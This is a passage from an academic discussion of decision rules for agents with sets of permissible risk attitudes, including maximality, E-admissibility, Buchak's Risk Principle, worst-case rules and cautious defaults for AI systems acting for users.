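The theorem specifies when the agent prefers one option to another, but not what it may choose when it has no preference. That requires a further principle, and the simplest is maximality, which permits any option to which the agent prefers no other. The agent's preferences also don't determine exactly which attitudes are in its set. REU is linear in the risk function, so an option that has a higher REU than another on two attitudes also has a higher REU on any average of the two. Adding those averages to the set therefore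 changes no unanimous preference, and maximality permits the same options as before.

Including averages of the residents' attitudes in the set can change which options E-admissibility permits. For example, a town might have two residents, one neutral (k = 1) and one cautious (k = 2), and a better version of Middle that saves either 21 people or 5, with equal chances. The neutral resident values this plan at 13 and Risky at 14. The cautious resident values it at 9 and Safe at 10. Neither ranks it first, so E-admissibility forbids it if the set contains only their two attitudes. An equal average of those attitudes gives a weight of 0.375 to the better half of an even gamble, which makes the plan worth 11, Risky 10.5 and Safe 10. If the set includes that average, E-admissibility permits the plan.

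A designer who uses E-admissibility must therefore decide whether an attitude midway between two permissible ones is itself permissible. Isaac Levi, the philosopher most associated with the rule, argued that a set of probability functions should include all such averages, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If the set represents leeway, the same policy makes sense for risk attitudes, since it would be odd to accept both k = 1 and k = 2 and nothing in between. It makes less sense if the set represents disagreement, because two residents of a town can have different attitudes without anyone holding one in between.

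### When every possible attitude agrees

If the agent treats every possible risk function as permissible, unanimity amounts to stochastic dominance as described in the previous section. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

If one gamble has at least as high a probability as another of reaching every level of value, then REU gives each of its gains at least as much weight, whatever the risk function. Now suppose gamble A has a 60% chance of saving at least 20 people and gamble B has a 50% chance. Then REU ranks A above B under some risk function, however much better B is in other respects. One such function is almost flat up to 50%, rises steeply to nearly 1 before 60%, and is almost flat again after that. An agent with this attitude cares almost exclusively about what it can achieve with a probability of about 55%. So if neither gamble dominates the other, each ranks higher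 under some risk function.

If the agent permits only risk-averse attitudes, unanimity amounts to second-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another in this sense if its average result is at least as high in the worst tenth of cases, in the worst fifth, and so on for every share up to all cases. This test works because any convex risk function is a weighted average of simple attitudes under which a gamble's value is its average result in some worst share of cases.

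Middle dominates an even chance of saving 24 people or nobody in this sense. Both save 12 people on average, but in the worst half of cases Middle saves 4 and the gamble saves none. Middle does not dominate Risky, because Risky's overall average is 14. Safe dominates neither Middle nor Risky, because both have higher overall averages than Safe. Maccheroni presents his theorem partly as a foundation for orders like these, which economists use to compare the riskiness of investments and the inequality of incomes.

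Sets of utility functions lead to the same two orders. All increasing utility functions agree on how to rank two gambles exactly when one first-order dominates the other, and all concave ones agree exactly when one second-order dominates the other. An agent that accepts every degree of caution therefore has the same unanimous preferences whether it represents caution with utilities or with risk functions. The choice matters for narrower sets, as with the small gambles in the previous section.

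An agent with such a wide set can rule out very little, so most of the useful guidance comes from limits on the set. If the agent permits every risk-averse attitude, both rules let it save 10 people for certain instead of taking an even chance of saving 10,000. If k is limited to between 1 and 2, an even chance of saving 44 people is better than saving 10 for certain under every permitted attitude, so both rules require the gamble.

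### The case for permitting whatever is best on some attitude

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a version of E-admissibility in 1952, for agents with several probability functions. Weirich (2001), in *Risk's place in decision rules*, defends Good's rule against Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's more cautious proposal to pick the option with the highest minimum expected utility. Weirich (2021), in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, extends Good's rule to pairs of probability and utility assignments. An agent may choose any act that maximises expected utility on at least one pair, and he claims that "no consideration supports a stricter requirement".

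He argues that any reason to pass over an option, other than a tie-breaker, is a reason to prefer something else. Such reasons already affect which assignments belong in the set. Suppose someone objects to Risky because it may save nobody. An agent with k = 1.2 gives that possibility more weight than a neutral agent does, and still ranks Risky first. If the objection is strong enough to make Risky unacceptable, it is also strong enough to exclude k = 1.2 from the set. If k = 1.2 stays in the set, the agent has already taken the objection into account, and it would be wrong to use the objection again to forbid Risky.

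One objection is that the rule gives too little guidance. Weirich discusses a professor who can't decide whether to become an administrator. She doesn't prefer either job and isn't indifferent between them, so the rule allows her to choose either. He thinks this seems unsatisfactory only because we suspect that she could compare the jobs if she imagined them more vividly. The rule requires her to do that first, because it applies only once her assignments are as precise as her situation warrants. If the jobs are still incomparable after that, it no longer seems strange that she may take either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Williamson objects to sets of probabilities on the grounds that incomparable options lead to paralysis. But an agent that may choose either of two options doesn't need to wait for a reason to favor one.

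The requirement to reflect first is hard to meet in practice. In the model Weirich uses, agents know their own minds and reflection takes them no time or effort. A commercial agent may have a wide set of risk attitudes only because its developers never asked its users anything. Weirich's argument doesn't show that such an agent may choose whatever option its set allows.

His defence also differs from Buchak's theory by including an option's risk in each of its possible outcomes, so a cautious person assigns those outcomes lower utilities. To redescribe the rescue plans this way for the attitude k = 2, we subtract 7 from the utilities of both of Risky's outcomes and 4 from those of both of Middle's. Their expected utilities are then 7 and 8, the same as their REUs, and Safe's remains 10. We can do the same for every other k, so Good's rule permits Safe and Risky on this description too. An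 agent has to choose one method, since subtracting a penalty for risk and then applying a cautious risk function would count the same caution twice.

The argument therefore still works with risk functions, as long as the risk functions, probabilities and utilities together capture everything that bears on the choice. But it supports permitting Safe and Risky much more strongly than it supports ruling out Middle. Weirich says that Good's rule in effect requires only that the agent prefer no other option to the one it picks. That is true with two options, but with three it describes maximality instead. The rescue agent doesn't prefer either alternative to Middle, because neither beats it on every attitude, yet Good's rule still forbids Middle.

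A defender of E-admissibility can reply that choosing Middle is a mistake on every permissible attitude, because the agent should have chosen Risky if k is below 1.485 and Safe if k is above it. A defender of maximality will say that this isn't yet an objection to Middle, because there is no one plan that the agent should have chosen instead. In the literature on sets of probabilities, defenders of E-admissibility answer this by using a coin toss to construct an alternative.

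### Whether a coin toss beats Middle

Troffaes illustrates the argument with a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. The options include a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a sure 2.35. The sure amount is not the best option at any probability of heads. Maximality still permits it, because no single alternative is better throughout the range.

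Suppose the agent takes the first bet with a probability of 20% and the second with a probability of 80%. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if the coin lands heads and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 if it lands tails. The mixture is therefore better than the sure 2.35 on every probability function in the set. Troffaes suggests that we should perhaps not regard the sure amount as optimal, and he proves that no mixture is better than an E-admissible option on every probability function in the set. He also points out that maximality and E-admissibility coincide if the agent can randomise as it likes.

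The argument depends on expected utility being linear, meaning that a mixture is worth the weighted average of its parts. If the same were true of REU, the argument would work against Middle as well. Each attitude gives the better half of an even gamble a weight of w = 0.5ᵏ. Safe is worth 10 and Risky is worth 28w, so an average with 40% on Safe and 60% on Risky is 4 + 16.8w. Middle is worth 4 + 16w, which is lower for every attitude in the set.

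But an agent with a cautious risk function doesn't value a mixture at the average of its parts. Tossing a fair coin to choose between Safe and Risky gives a 25% chance of saving nobody, a 50% chance of saving 10 people and a 25% chance of saving 28. The REU of the coin toss is 10 × 0.75ᵏ + 18 × 0.25ᵏ. At k = 1 this is 12, the same as Middle. At k = 2 it is 6.75, while Middle is worth 8. The average of the REUs of Safe and Risky at k = 2 is 8.5, so the agent values the coin toss at 1.75 lives less than that average.

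Different odds don't help. If the agent carries out Risky with probability q and Safe otherwise, the mixture is worth 10 + 4q at k = 1 and 10 − 10q + 7q² at k = 2. It beats Middle at k = 1 only if q is above 0.5, and at k = 2 only if q is below about 0.24. If the mixture also includes Middle, it is worth more than 12 at k = 1 only if Risky is more likely than Safe, and every such mixture is worth less than 8 at k = 2. So no mixture of the three plans is better than Middle on every attitude.

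The conclusion is the same if the agent values the plans first and only then considers the coin. At k = 2, the toss is then an even gamble between something worth 10 and something worth 7, so its REU is 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.75, still below 8. Again, no other odds beat Middle at both k = 1 and k = 2. The argument would work only if the agent were cautious about rescues but neutral about the toss used to choose between them, and it is hard to see why a cautious principal would want that.

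The argument also fails if risk is counted as part of the outcomes, as Weirich does. If Risky's outcomes are worse because of the risk the agent runs, then the outcomes of a coin toss between Safe and Risky must include the risk of the toss. Saving 10 people because the coin selected Safe is then worth less than saving 10 people by choosing Safe, so the coin toss is again worth less than the average of Safe and Risky.

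Randomisation still rules out some options. Suppose a plan has an even chance of saving 16 people or 5. It is never best on any attitude from k = 1 to k = 2, but it beats Safe at k = 1 and Risky at k = 2, so maximality permits it when the alternatives are Safe and Risky. An 85% chance of Safe and a 15% chance of Risky is better than the plan on every one of these attitudes, with a value of 10.6 against 10.5 at k = 1 and about 8.7 against 7.75 at k = 2. If this mixture is also available to the agent, maximality forbids the plan. In the theory of sets of probabilities, maximality would forbid every never-best option once the agent could randomise, but with risk functions it still permits some of them, including Middle.

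### Averages without a coin

Yaari's axiom suggests a better version of the argument for risk functions, which combines payoffs instead of probabilities. Suppose that Safe, Middle and Risky are investments that depend on the same coin toss, and that the agent can divide its money between them. If it puts 40% into Safe and 60% into Risky, it gets 4 + 16.8 = 20.8 on heads and 4 on tails. Middle pays 20 on heads and 4 on tails. The combination pays more on heads and the same on tails, so it is better than Middle under every attitude.

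This works because REU is linear in payoffs when all the payoffs rise and fall together. For such options, the argument against maximality also works with shared investments instead of coin tosses, provided that the set includes averages of its members. An agent that can buy any fraction of each asset therefore has little reason to choose never-best options, and maximality will forbid them once the agent counts the combinations among its options. A rescue service with one team can't send 60% of it to carry out Risky, so the combination isn't available to it.

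Suppose instead that the set represents ignorance of the principal's attitude, and that the agent assigns a probability to each value of k and picks the plan with the highest average REU. Because REU is linear in the risk function, this is equivalent to acting on a single averaged attitude. That attitude gives the better half of an even gamble a weight between 0.25 and 0.5, and Middle isn't best at any weight in that range, so the agent will never choose Middle, whatever probabilities it assigns. E-admissibility is therefore right to forbid Middle on the ignorance reading, assuming, as before, that a life counts for the same amount on every attitude.

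### The price of E-admissibility

E-admissibility is harder to defend if the set doesn't represent ignorance. It also has the awkward feature that Middle is permissible when the only alternative is Safe, and when the only alternative is Risky, but not when both are available.

| Available plans | Maximality permits | E-admissibility permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and Middle | both | both |
| Middle and Risky | both | both |
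| Safe, Middle and Risky | all three | Safe and Risky |

Suppose Safe needs a boat and Risky needs a helicopter. Under E-admissibility, the agent may choose Middle if only one of the two vehicles is working, but not if both are. This violates what economists call expansion consistency, the principle that an option acceptable in each of two menus should also be acceptable when the menus are combined. Maximality always satisfies this principle, because if no rival beats a plan in either menu, none beats it in the combined menu.

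The violation arises because no attitude ranks Middle first when all three options are available. The attitudes that rank Middle above Safe are those with k below 1.415, and they all rank Risky above Middle. The attitudes that rank Middle above Risky are those with k above 1.585, and they all rank Safe above Middle. If we think of the agent as obliged to act on some permissible attitude, we should expect this violation, and expansion consistency looks too strong.

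The prohibition on Middle is harder to explain to someone who wanted it. When an agent that uses maximality refuses an option, it can name one alternative that every attitude prefers. An agent that uses E-admissibility can say only that each attitude prefers some other plan to Middle. Whichever plan it chooses, some attitudes in the set rank that plan below Middle. If it chooses Safe, a risk-neutral principal gets a plan she values at 10 instead of Middle, which she values at 12.

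De Bock shows that for sets of probabilities, given some background axioms, maximality is the only rule that depends entirely on comparisons between pairs of options. E-admissibility is the only one with a property he calls mixing, which means that if the rule rejects an option when the agent can mix the alternatives, it also rejects that option when the agent can't. No rule has both properties unless the set contains just one probability function.

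Maximality still depends only on comparisons between pairs of options when we replace probabilities with risk functions, but De Bock's proof doesn't carry over. It関 relies on a background axiom that adding the same gamble to every option should never change the choice. Suppose that a coin decides Middle's result, and that a second team will save 16 people if it lands tails, whatever the agent does. Without the second team, an agent with k = 2 would choose Safe, which is worth 10, over Middle, which is worth 8. With the second team, Middle leads to 20 people saved for certain, while Safe leads to 26 on tails and 10 on heads, which is worth 14. The agent now prefers Middle, because the second team makes up for Middle's worse result on tails. Any foundation for the two rules with sets of risk functions would have to do without that axiom.

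Expansion consistency matters most if the set represents disagreement. Middle shares the loss between the neutral resident and the cautious one more evenly than Safe or Risky does. E-admissibility rules out Middle because it is nobody's first choice, but the same is true of many good compromises. Maximality permits Middle but gives the agent no reason to choose it. The agent could choose Safe every time, and the neutral resident would have no complaint under the rule.

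## Defaulting to the most cautious attitude

Maximality and E-admissibility permit the rescue agent to choose either Safe or Risky. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) defends a principle that removes this freedom when the agent doesn't know its principal's attitude. Under her Risk Principle, when we decide for one other person, we should choose as though he had "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", unless we know his attitude to risk, in which case we should choose as he would.

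Suppose again that the reasonable attitudes run from k = 1 to k = 2. An agent that knows nothing about its principal must act on k = 2 and choose Safe, which ranks first on that attitude. If the principal says she is risk neutral, the agent must choose Risky. The agent always has an answer and never needs to estimate how likely each attitude is.

Buchak doesn't settle whether we need to know the person's general attitude to risk, his attitude in the relevant area of life, or his view of this particular choice. She also leaves open whether his consent, rather than our knowledge, allows us to take a risk for him, and whether we should follow an unreasonable attitude.

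### The cases behind the principle

Suppose an acquaintance has a sore shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. Either treatment seems reasonable for one's own shoulder. But Buchak thinks we should give the acquaintance ice, and that he could criticise us for using heat even if it worked. Heat would still be right if a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely.

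She contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes we don't know. We may pick a flavour arbitrarily, and learning that most people prefer chocolate is a good enough reason to buy chocolate. But in her view, learning that most people would risk the heat is not a good enough reason to risk it on someone's behalf if a sizeable minority would refuse.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, adds the case of a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to make them late by stopping to fix the belts, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to ride without belts.

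The seatbelt case is good evidence that some risks require permission, but weaker evidence that we should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. A crash could kill someone and the repair takes only a few minutes, so a risk-neutral driver would probably fix the belts too. Many people also think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to benefit them, which could explain both the seatbelt case and the shoulder case. Heat might cause intense pain, while ice would at worst leave the shoulder as it was.

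*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey of the philosophical debate, gives a medical example that does better on both counts. One treatment is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. The gamble loses 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient would take it, but anyone with k above about 1.12 would accept the certain loss. If the patient is unconscious and nobody knows her attitude, the Risk Principle requires the doctor to choose the certain loss. That seems sensible, but it is much less obvious that a doctor who chose the gamble would wrong her.

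Buchak says the principle fits our considered practices, but people's actual behaviour gives it little support. The survey reports a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that people are sometimes more cautious for others than for themselves and sometimes less, depending on the context. It also found that people's decisions for others have little to do with what they predict those others would decide. So people don't consistently follow either half of the Risk Principle. They may be failing to do what they should, but then the principle needs an argument that doesn't rely on what they do.

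Even the requirement to follow a known attitude is controversial. Luc Bovens argues that it can be reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would choose for themselves, even if they are rational and fully informed. A decision-maker may say that she can't let such a bad outcome happen on her watch. One reply, given in the survey, is that if risk attitudes are the decision-maker's prerogative, it is unclear why she should be free only to be more cautious, not more daring. Bovens's argument also seems to fit software poorly. The nearest equivalent is a developer's fear of liability, which gives the developer a reason for caution but does not benefit the user.

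### Who could complain

Buchak's main argument is based on the complaints someone could make about a choice we made for him. If a different choice would have turned out better, he can ask us to justify ours. If we used heat and his muscle was pulled, we can say that it might have been a spasm. If we used ice and he had a spasm, we can say that it might have been a pulled muscle. She thinks the first answer sounds irresponsible and the second doesn't, because someone who ends up worse off is owed a stronger justification. The default is therefore more cautious than risk neutrality. It is less cautious than maximin, the rule that considers only the worst outcome, because even someone who ends up fairly well off is owed some justification if he could have done better.

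The obvious objection is that forgone gains are also losses. Suppose that relief is worth 12 to the acquaintance, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. Using ice on a spasm leaves him 8 worse off than heat would, while using heat on a pulled muscle leaves him only 6 worse off than ice would. A risk-neutral acquaintance could fairly complain that we gave up an even chance of gaining 8 to protect him from an even chance of losing 6. To dismiss his complaint, we have to give extra weight to how he fares in the worse outcome, which is what a cautious risk attitude does. The argument for defaulting to caution therefore seems circular.

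Buchak raises a version of this objection in her 2019 article. She concedes that she doesn't know why there is an asymmetry, and relies instead on cases like the seatbelts. In later work, as *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports, she suggests that choosing for someone under risk is like distributing benefits among his possible future selves, and that we should be especially concerned for the worst-off self. This would explain the asymmetry, but it seems to justify too much caution. If his worst-off possible self has a special claim on us, that claim doesn't obviously disappear when we learn that he likes taking risks.

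Some cases also favour the opposite default. The survey describes an argument by Hecht that we may take risks on someone's behalf if a gamble offers her a chance of a minimally decent life and the safe option doesn't. Suppose she needs 10 units of some resource to live decently, and we can give her either 6 for certain or an even chance of 11 or 2. If we choose the 6, we make sure that she falls short, and it would be odd to say that she could never fault us for that. One could reply that her utility rises sharply at 10 units, so even a cautious attitude recommends the gamble if we use the right utilities. That reply works for some versions of the case, but someone who accepts it is no longer relying on the idea that she could never fault us for choosing the safe option.

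The Risk Principle therefore seems to deserve more confidence when the bad outcome is an injury that the agent would itself cause than when every option is a way of helping. The rescue agent's options are all ways of helping. If it chooses Safe for a risk-neutral principal, she can say that it gave up 4 lives in expectation because of a risk attitude she doesn't hold.

### How cautious the default should be

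Buchak speculates that it is not unreasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution. She acknowledges that most people are far less cautious.

In the family of attitudes r(p) = pᵏ, a ratio of five to one means giving the better half of an even gamble a weight of 1/6, so k is about 2.6. An agent with this attitude would save 10 people for certain unless an even chance offered more than 60. At k = 2, the threshold would be only 40. The higher limit also reduces the value of Risky from 7 to about 4.7 and of Middle from 8 to about 6.7, so an agent that always acts on the limit is sensitive to where the designer sets it.

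Buchak notes that the ratio roughly matches a study by Erik Nord of hypothetical medical choices, in which people gave about five times as much weight to the worse-off half of a group. But the study measured attitudes to inequality between people, and she points out in her 2017 article that most of Nord's participants were much less cautious about risks to themselves. The match is therefore weak evidence about how cautious a reasonable person can be.

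In her climate policy example, much less caution than this is enough to favor the precautionary policy. An industrious policy carries a 5% chance of a six-degree rise in temperature, and a precautionary policy reduces the chance to 1%. Future people get a utility of −10,000 if the rise happens. If it doesn't, they get 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary one. The expected utilities are −25 for the industrious policy and −100 for the precautionary one, so risk-neutral future people would prefer the industrious policy. With k = 2.5, the values are about −764 and −248, and they would prefer the precautionary policy.

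But the preference already changes when k is about 1.18. A default that was only slightly cautious would support the same policy, so the example gives no reason to adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude. Present people would lose only 1,000 from the rise, and they would prefer the industrious policy until k reached about 9.8. Buchak argues that future people's preference should prevail because there are at least as many of them and they have more to lose.

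She also considers whether we should attribute a typical attitude to someone we don't know, perhaps the average for people of his age or nationality. She answers that the Risk Principle can allow this to the extent that such information gives us knowledge of his preferences, or justified beliefs about them. This makes the principle more flexible, but what it recommends then depends heavily on how much evidence is enough. Suppose that the rescue agent is 95% confident that its principal is neutral and 5% confident that its principal has k = 2. If this falls short of knowledge, the agent must choose Safe. On the earlier figures, Safe has an expected shortfall of 3.8 lives (95% of 4), while Risky has one of 0.15 (5% of 3). A slightly higher confidence might count as knowledge, and the agent would then switch to Risky, but it is hard to see why such a small difference in evidence should change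 the choice.

### When no attitude is the most cautious

The Risk Principle assumes that one of the reasonable attitudes is the most cautious. In the family r(p) = pᵏ, a higher k gives less weight to every uncertain gain, so k = 2 is the most cautious attitude in the rescue agent's set and gives every gamble its lowest value. Acting on this attitude (the most-cautious rule) is therefore the same as valuing each plan by the lowest value any attitude gives it (the worst-case rule), and both rules lead to Safe.

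The two rules differ when risk functions cross. Suppose attitude A has the risk function r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.81. Attitude B gives these chances weights of 0.4 and 0.75, and its risk function runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through those two points to (1, 1). Someone with attitude B is less averse to a coin flip than someone with attitude A, but more averse to a 10% risk of failure. Both attitudes are risk averse, but neither is more cautious overall.

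| Plan | Value on A | Value on B | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of saving 52, otherwise nobody | 13.0 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| 90% chance of saving 24, otherwise nobody | 19.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Save 19 for certain | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

The most-cautious rule doesn't apply here, because no attitude in the set is the most cautious. The worst-case rule requires saving 19 for certain. That plan isn't the best on either attitude, so E-admissibility would forbid it if the set contains only A and B. Maximality would permit it, because neither of the other plans is better on both attitudes. So an agent that follows the worst-case rule doesn't always act on one of the attitudes in its set.

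Buchak gives a formal definition of the default in a note, and it is different again. For each probability, she takes the lowest weight that any reasonable attitude gives it:

r′(p) = the minimum of r(p) over all reasonable risk functions r

With A and B, this combines A's weight of 0.25 for a 50% chance with B's weight of 0.75 for a 90% chance. The resulting risk function isn't convex in this case, contrary to her tentative assumption, because its slope drops from about 1.66 to 0.875 at a probability of about 0.83, where B's weights replace A's.

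A more serious problem with the definition is that it can make the agent turn down a risk that everyone with a reasonable attitude would take. Consider a plan with a 50% chance of saving 19 people, a 40% chance of saving 10 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The plan is worth 10.35 under attitude A and 11.1 under attitude B, so it is better than Safe under both. But it is worth only 9.75 under the combined function, so the agent must choose Safe.

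This is hard to square with Buchak's argument. She says we are justified in choosing an option if no reasonable person would reject it as too risky. If A and B are the only reasonable attitudes, no reasonable person would reject this plan in favour of Safe. Her argument fits the worst-case rule better, since that rule gives the plan its lower value of 10.35 and permits it. More generally, if one plan has a higher value than another under every attitude in the set, it also has a higher value under the worst-case rule.

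### Valuing each option by its lowest value

The economists Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva published a theory in 2015, cautious expected utility, that values gambles in this way. Their agent has a set of utility functions for money and values a gamble at its lowest certainty equivalent under any of them. She has to compare certainty equivalents because utilities from different functions have no common scale, while sums of money do. The rescue agent doesn't need to convert its REUs, because they are already certainty equivalents.

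The theory's main axiom is negative certainty independence. If the agent finds a gamble at least as good as a sure sum, the axiom requires that she still does when we mix each with the same third option in the same proportions. The rationale is that the sure sum's special attraction is its certainty. If that didn't make her prefer it to the gamble, she has even less reason to prefer it once the mixture makes it uncertain. The axiom lets an agent who prefers the sure sum switch to the gamble after mixing, so it allows the usual Allais preferences.

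This axiom doesn't carry over to risk functions, even when the agent has a single cautious one. At k = 2, an even chance of saving 40 people or nobody is worth exactly as much as saving 10 for certain. Suppose the agent gets the option it picks only if a fair coin lands tails, and saves 12 people if it lands heads. Picking the gamble then gives a 25% chance of saving nobody, a 50% chance of saving 12 and a 25% chance of saving 40, which is worth 8.5. Picking the sure 10 gives an even chance of saving 10 or 12, which is worth 10.5. Mixing has made the sure option worth more than the gamble, which the axiom rules out.

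A version about averaging payoffs does carry over, provided that the payoffs rise and fall together, as in Yaari's theory. Suppose a gamble is worth at least 10 under every attitude. If we average its payoffs with those of another gamble that rises and falls with it, the result is worth at least as much under every attitude as the average of a sure 10 and that other gamble. Its lowest value is therefore at least as high too.

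Cautious expected utility has a second derivation, whose logic applies directly to risk functions. It starts with an agent that prefers one option to another only if every attitude in its set ranks them that way, and adds the rule that the agent takes the sure outcome whenever the attitudes disagree about a gamble and a sure outcome. Under the attitudes from k = 1 to k = 2, Risky is worth between 7 and 14. It is better than saving 6 for certain under all of them but worse than saving 8 for certain under some, so the agent must choose the sure 8. By the same reasoning, it must choose any sure number above 7 over Risky and reject any below 7, so Risky is worth 7 to the agent, and Middle is likewise worth 8. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must therefore prefer Middle to Risky, even though the added rule covers only choices between a gamble and a sure outcome.

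The derivation shows that a preference for certainty, even one used only to break ties, commits anyone who also accepts unanimity and transitivity to the worst-case rule for every pair of gambles. But this preference is the same asymmetry that Buchak could not explain. A person who sees nothing special about certainty could adopt the opposite rule instead and take the gamble whenever the attitudes disagree. She would then value every gamble by its highest value under any of the attitudes, and prefer Risky at 14 to Middle at 12.

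Operations researchers use the worst-case rule and call it preference robust optimisation, as in Armbruster and Delage's method for incomplete preference information. Once the principal's past choices have narrowed the set of permissible risk attitudes, a computer finds the lowest value each plan could still have, and the agent picks the plan whose lowest value is highest. If the principal has chosen a sure 10 over an even chance of 24, but an even chance of 32 over a sure 10, the lowest possible values are 10 for Safe, 9 for Middle and 8.75 for Risky, so the agent chooses Safe.

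Defaulting to the most cautious attitude can give absurd results if the set is too wide. If the agent knows only these two answers and that the principal is risk averse, the lowest value of a 99% chance of saving 100 people is about 61.9, as before. The agent would therefore save 62 people for certain instead. This value comes from an attitude that few people are likely to have, with a risk function that rises slowly up to a probability of 99% and then almost vertically. If the principal also said she would take the 99% chance over saving 90 people for certain, the lowest value would rise to at least 90.

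New information only removes attitudes from the set, so it can never reduce a plan's lowest value. An agent that follows the worst-case rule therefore becomes less cautious or stays equally cautious as it learns about its principal.

### Cautious choices for a group

The Risk Principle is about choices for one person, but Buchak also uses it to choose policies for a society. She imagines people choosing behind a veil of ignorance, where none of them knows which member of society they will be. They treat each policy as a gamble in which they have an equal chance of being anyone, and evaluate it with the default risk attitude. Because that attitude gives extra weight to worse outcomes, it gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off.

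Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that this approach has a problem when a policy's results are uncertain. He assumes that everyone has the same cautious attitude, and his examples use the weights given by r(p) = p². In one case, the first policy gives Ann and Bob 3 units of well-being each. The second gives 8 units to one of them, chosen by a fair coin toss, and nothing to the other. Each values the second policy at 2, so both prefer the first. But the second is certain to produce a total of 8 units, while the first produces only 6. An agent that wants the highest total must either ignore what both people prefer or choose a policy that is certain to produce less.

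Buchak can avoid this conflict by giving more weight to the worse-off person. If that person's weight is 3/4, an outcome of 8 and 0 is worth only 2, so the equal policy is also better for the group. Other cases are harder to resolve. In the following table, Cat and Dan face two equally likely states of the world, and each pair gives Cat's well-being and then Dan's.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | Value to Cat | Value to Dan | Group value, outcomes first | Group value, people first | Group value behind the veil |
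|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 32 | 29 | 30 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 39 | 29 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 32 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

An agent that puts outcomes first works out how good each state would be for the group, giving more weight to the worse-off person, and then applies the cautious attitude to those results. It ranks C above D, although Cat and Dan both prefer D. Nebel objects that the agent is avoiding a risk that neither of them faces. D makes the group's result less predictable but gives each person better prospects than C.

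An agent that puts people first works out what each policy is worth to Cat and to Dan, and gives more weight to the lower of these values. It ranks E above D. This method never conflicts with their unanimous preferences, but D produces a better distribution than E in both states. The agent knows that it would regret choosing E, whichever state is real.

Someone behind the veil treats being Cat in state 1, Dan in state 1, Cat in state 2 and Dan in state 2 as four equally likely outcomes. She ranks F above E, although Cat and Dan both prefer E. She also ranks F above C, although C produces a better distribution in both states. Nebel argues that Buchak's argument really leads to this method, which has both defects. He also proves that the conflict arises for any departure of this kind from expected utility, not only with these particular weights, as long as two distributions are equally good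 when they differ only in who gets what.

A defender of the default could give up either the requirement to respect unanimous preferences or the requirement to choose what is better in every state. Buchak wants policies that we can justify to each person, which is a reason to keep the first requirement, because it is hard to justify C to Cat and Dan when both prefer D. Giving up the second seems more promising if the agent's main duty is to respect people's attitudes, though the agent would then sometimes choose a policy that is certain to have worse results.

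One result is more favourable to a cautious default. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Nissan-Rozen and Fiat argue for using a single attitude, either risk neutral or risk averse, in at least some choices for groups. Their standard is weaker than Nebel's and forbids an option only if another is certain to produce both a higher total and a more equal distribution. They argue that using a single attitude for everyone is the only way to meet this standard and respect unanimous preferences. A shared cautious attitude would qualify, but so would risk neutrality. They accept that a duty to follow people's known attitudes could undermine the argument.

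Choices that affect who will exist raise a further difficulty. Suppose humanity's future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −50, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of continuing is 40. But with Buchak's speculative ratio of five to one, and r(p) = pᵏ, continuing is worth about −10, so extinction is better. The figures are invented, but a cautious default will favour extinction whenever a terrible future is likely enough.

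The agent could try to avoid this conclusion by looking at each person's prospects before combining them, as in the people-first method. That works only if the same people exist whatever the agent chooses. Someone who will exist only if humanity survives has no level of well-being under extinction to compare with her life. It isn't clear what it would mean to respect her attitude to risk in this choice, so we can't simply extend the Risk Principle from our acquaintances to everyone who might live.

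Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, criticises another part of Buchak's argument. To value a social arrangement as a gamble, people behind the veil must know how many of them would end up in each social class. Weithman argues that nobody could know this for some arrangements, because the numbers depend on the wages people would demand, the jobs they would choose and the satisfaction they would get from their incomes. He adds that basic principles of justice shouldn't depend on such contingent facts even if we knew them. He explicitly sets the Risk Principle aside, so his argument doesn't affect the default for a single person, but it does count against using that default to derive principles for a whole society.

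### Cautious AI systems

An AI system that serves one user avoids most of these group problems, but it may still need a default. Thoma mentions a nursing robot that has to decide whether a symptom is serious enough to call a human nurse. If the robot doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk, the Risk Principle would make it call sooner than a risk-neutral robot would. Calling sooner is cautious for that patient, but it may not be cautious for the ward if the nurse has to leave someone else's bedside.

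Thoma also discusses proposals to let users choose the ethical settings of their own machines. Adding a setting for risk would reveal many users' attitudes, and the default would then matter only for people who never changed it. The right default may also depend on the agent's role. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a professional body regulates how lawyers act for their clients, while a personal assistant and her employer can set their own terms. A system in a role like the lawyer's has more reason to start from a fixed cautious standard.

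The OpenAI models discussed earlier are much less risk-averse than Buchak's limit allows, at least for even gambles. An agent with her five-to-one ratio would value a 50% chance of 20 tokens at about 3.3 tokens, less than half the value any of the models gave it. A developer who wants the cautious default will therefore have to train or specify it.

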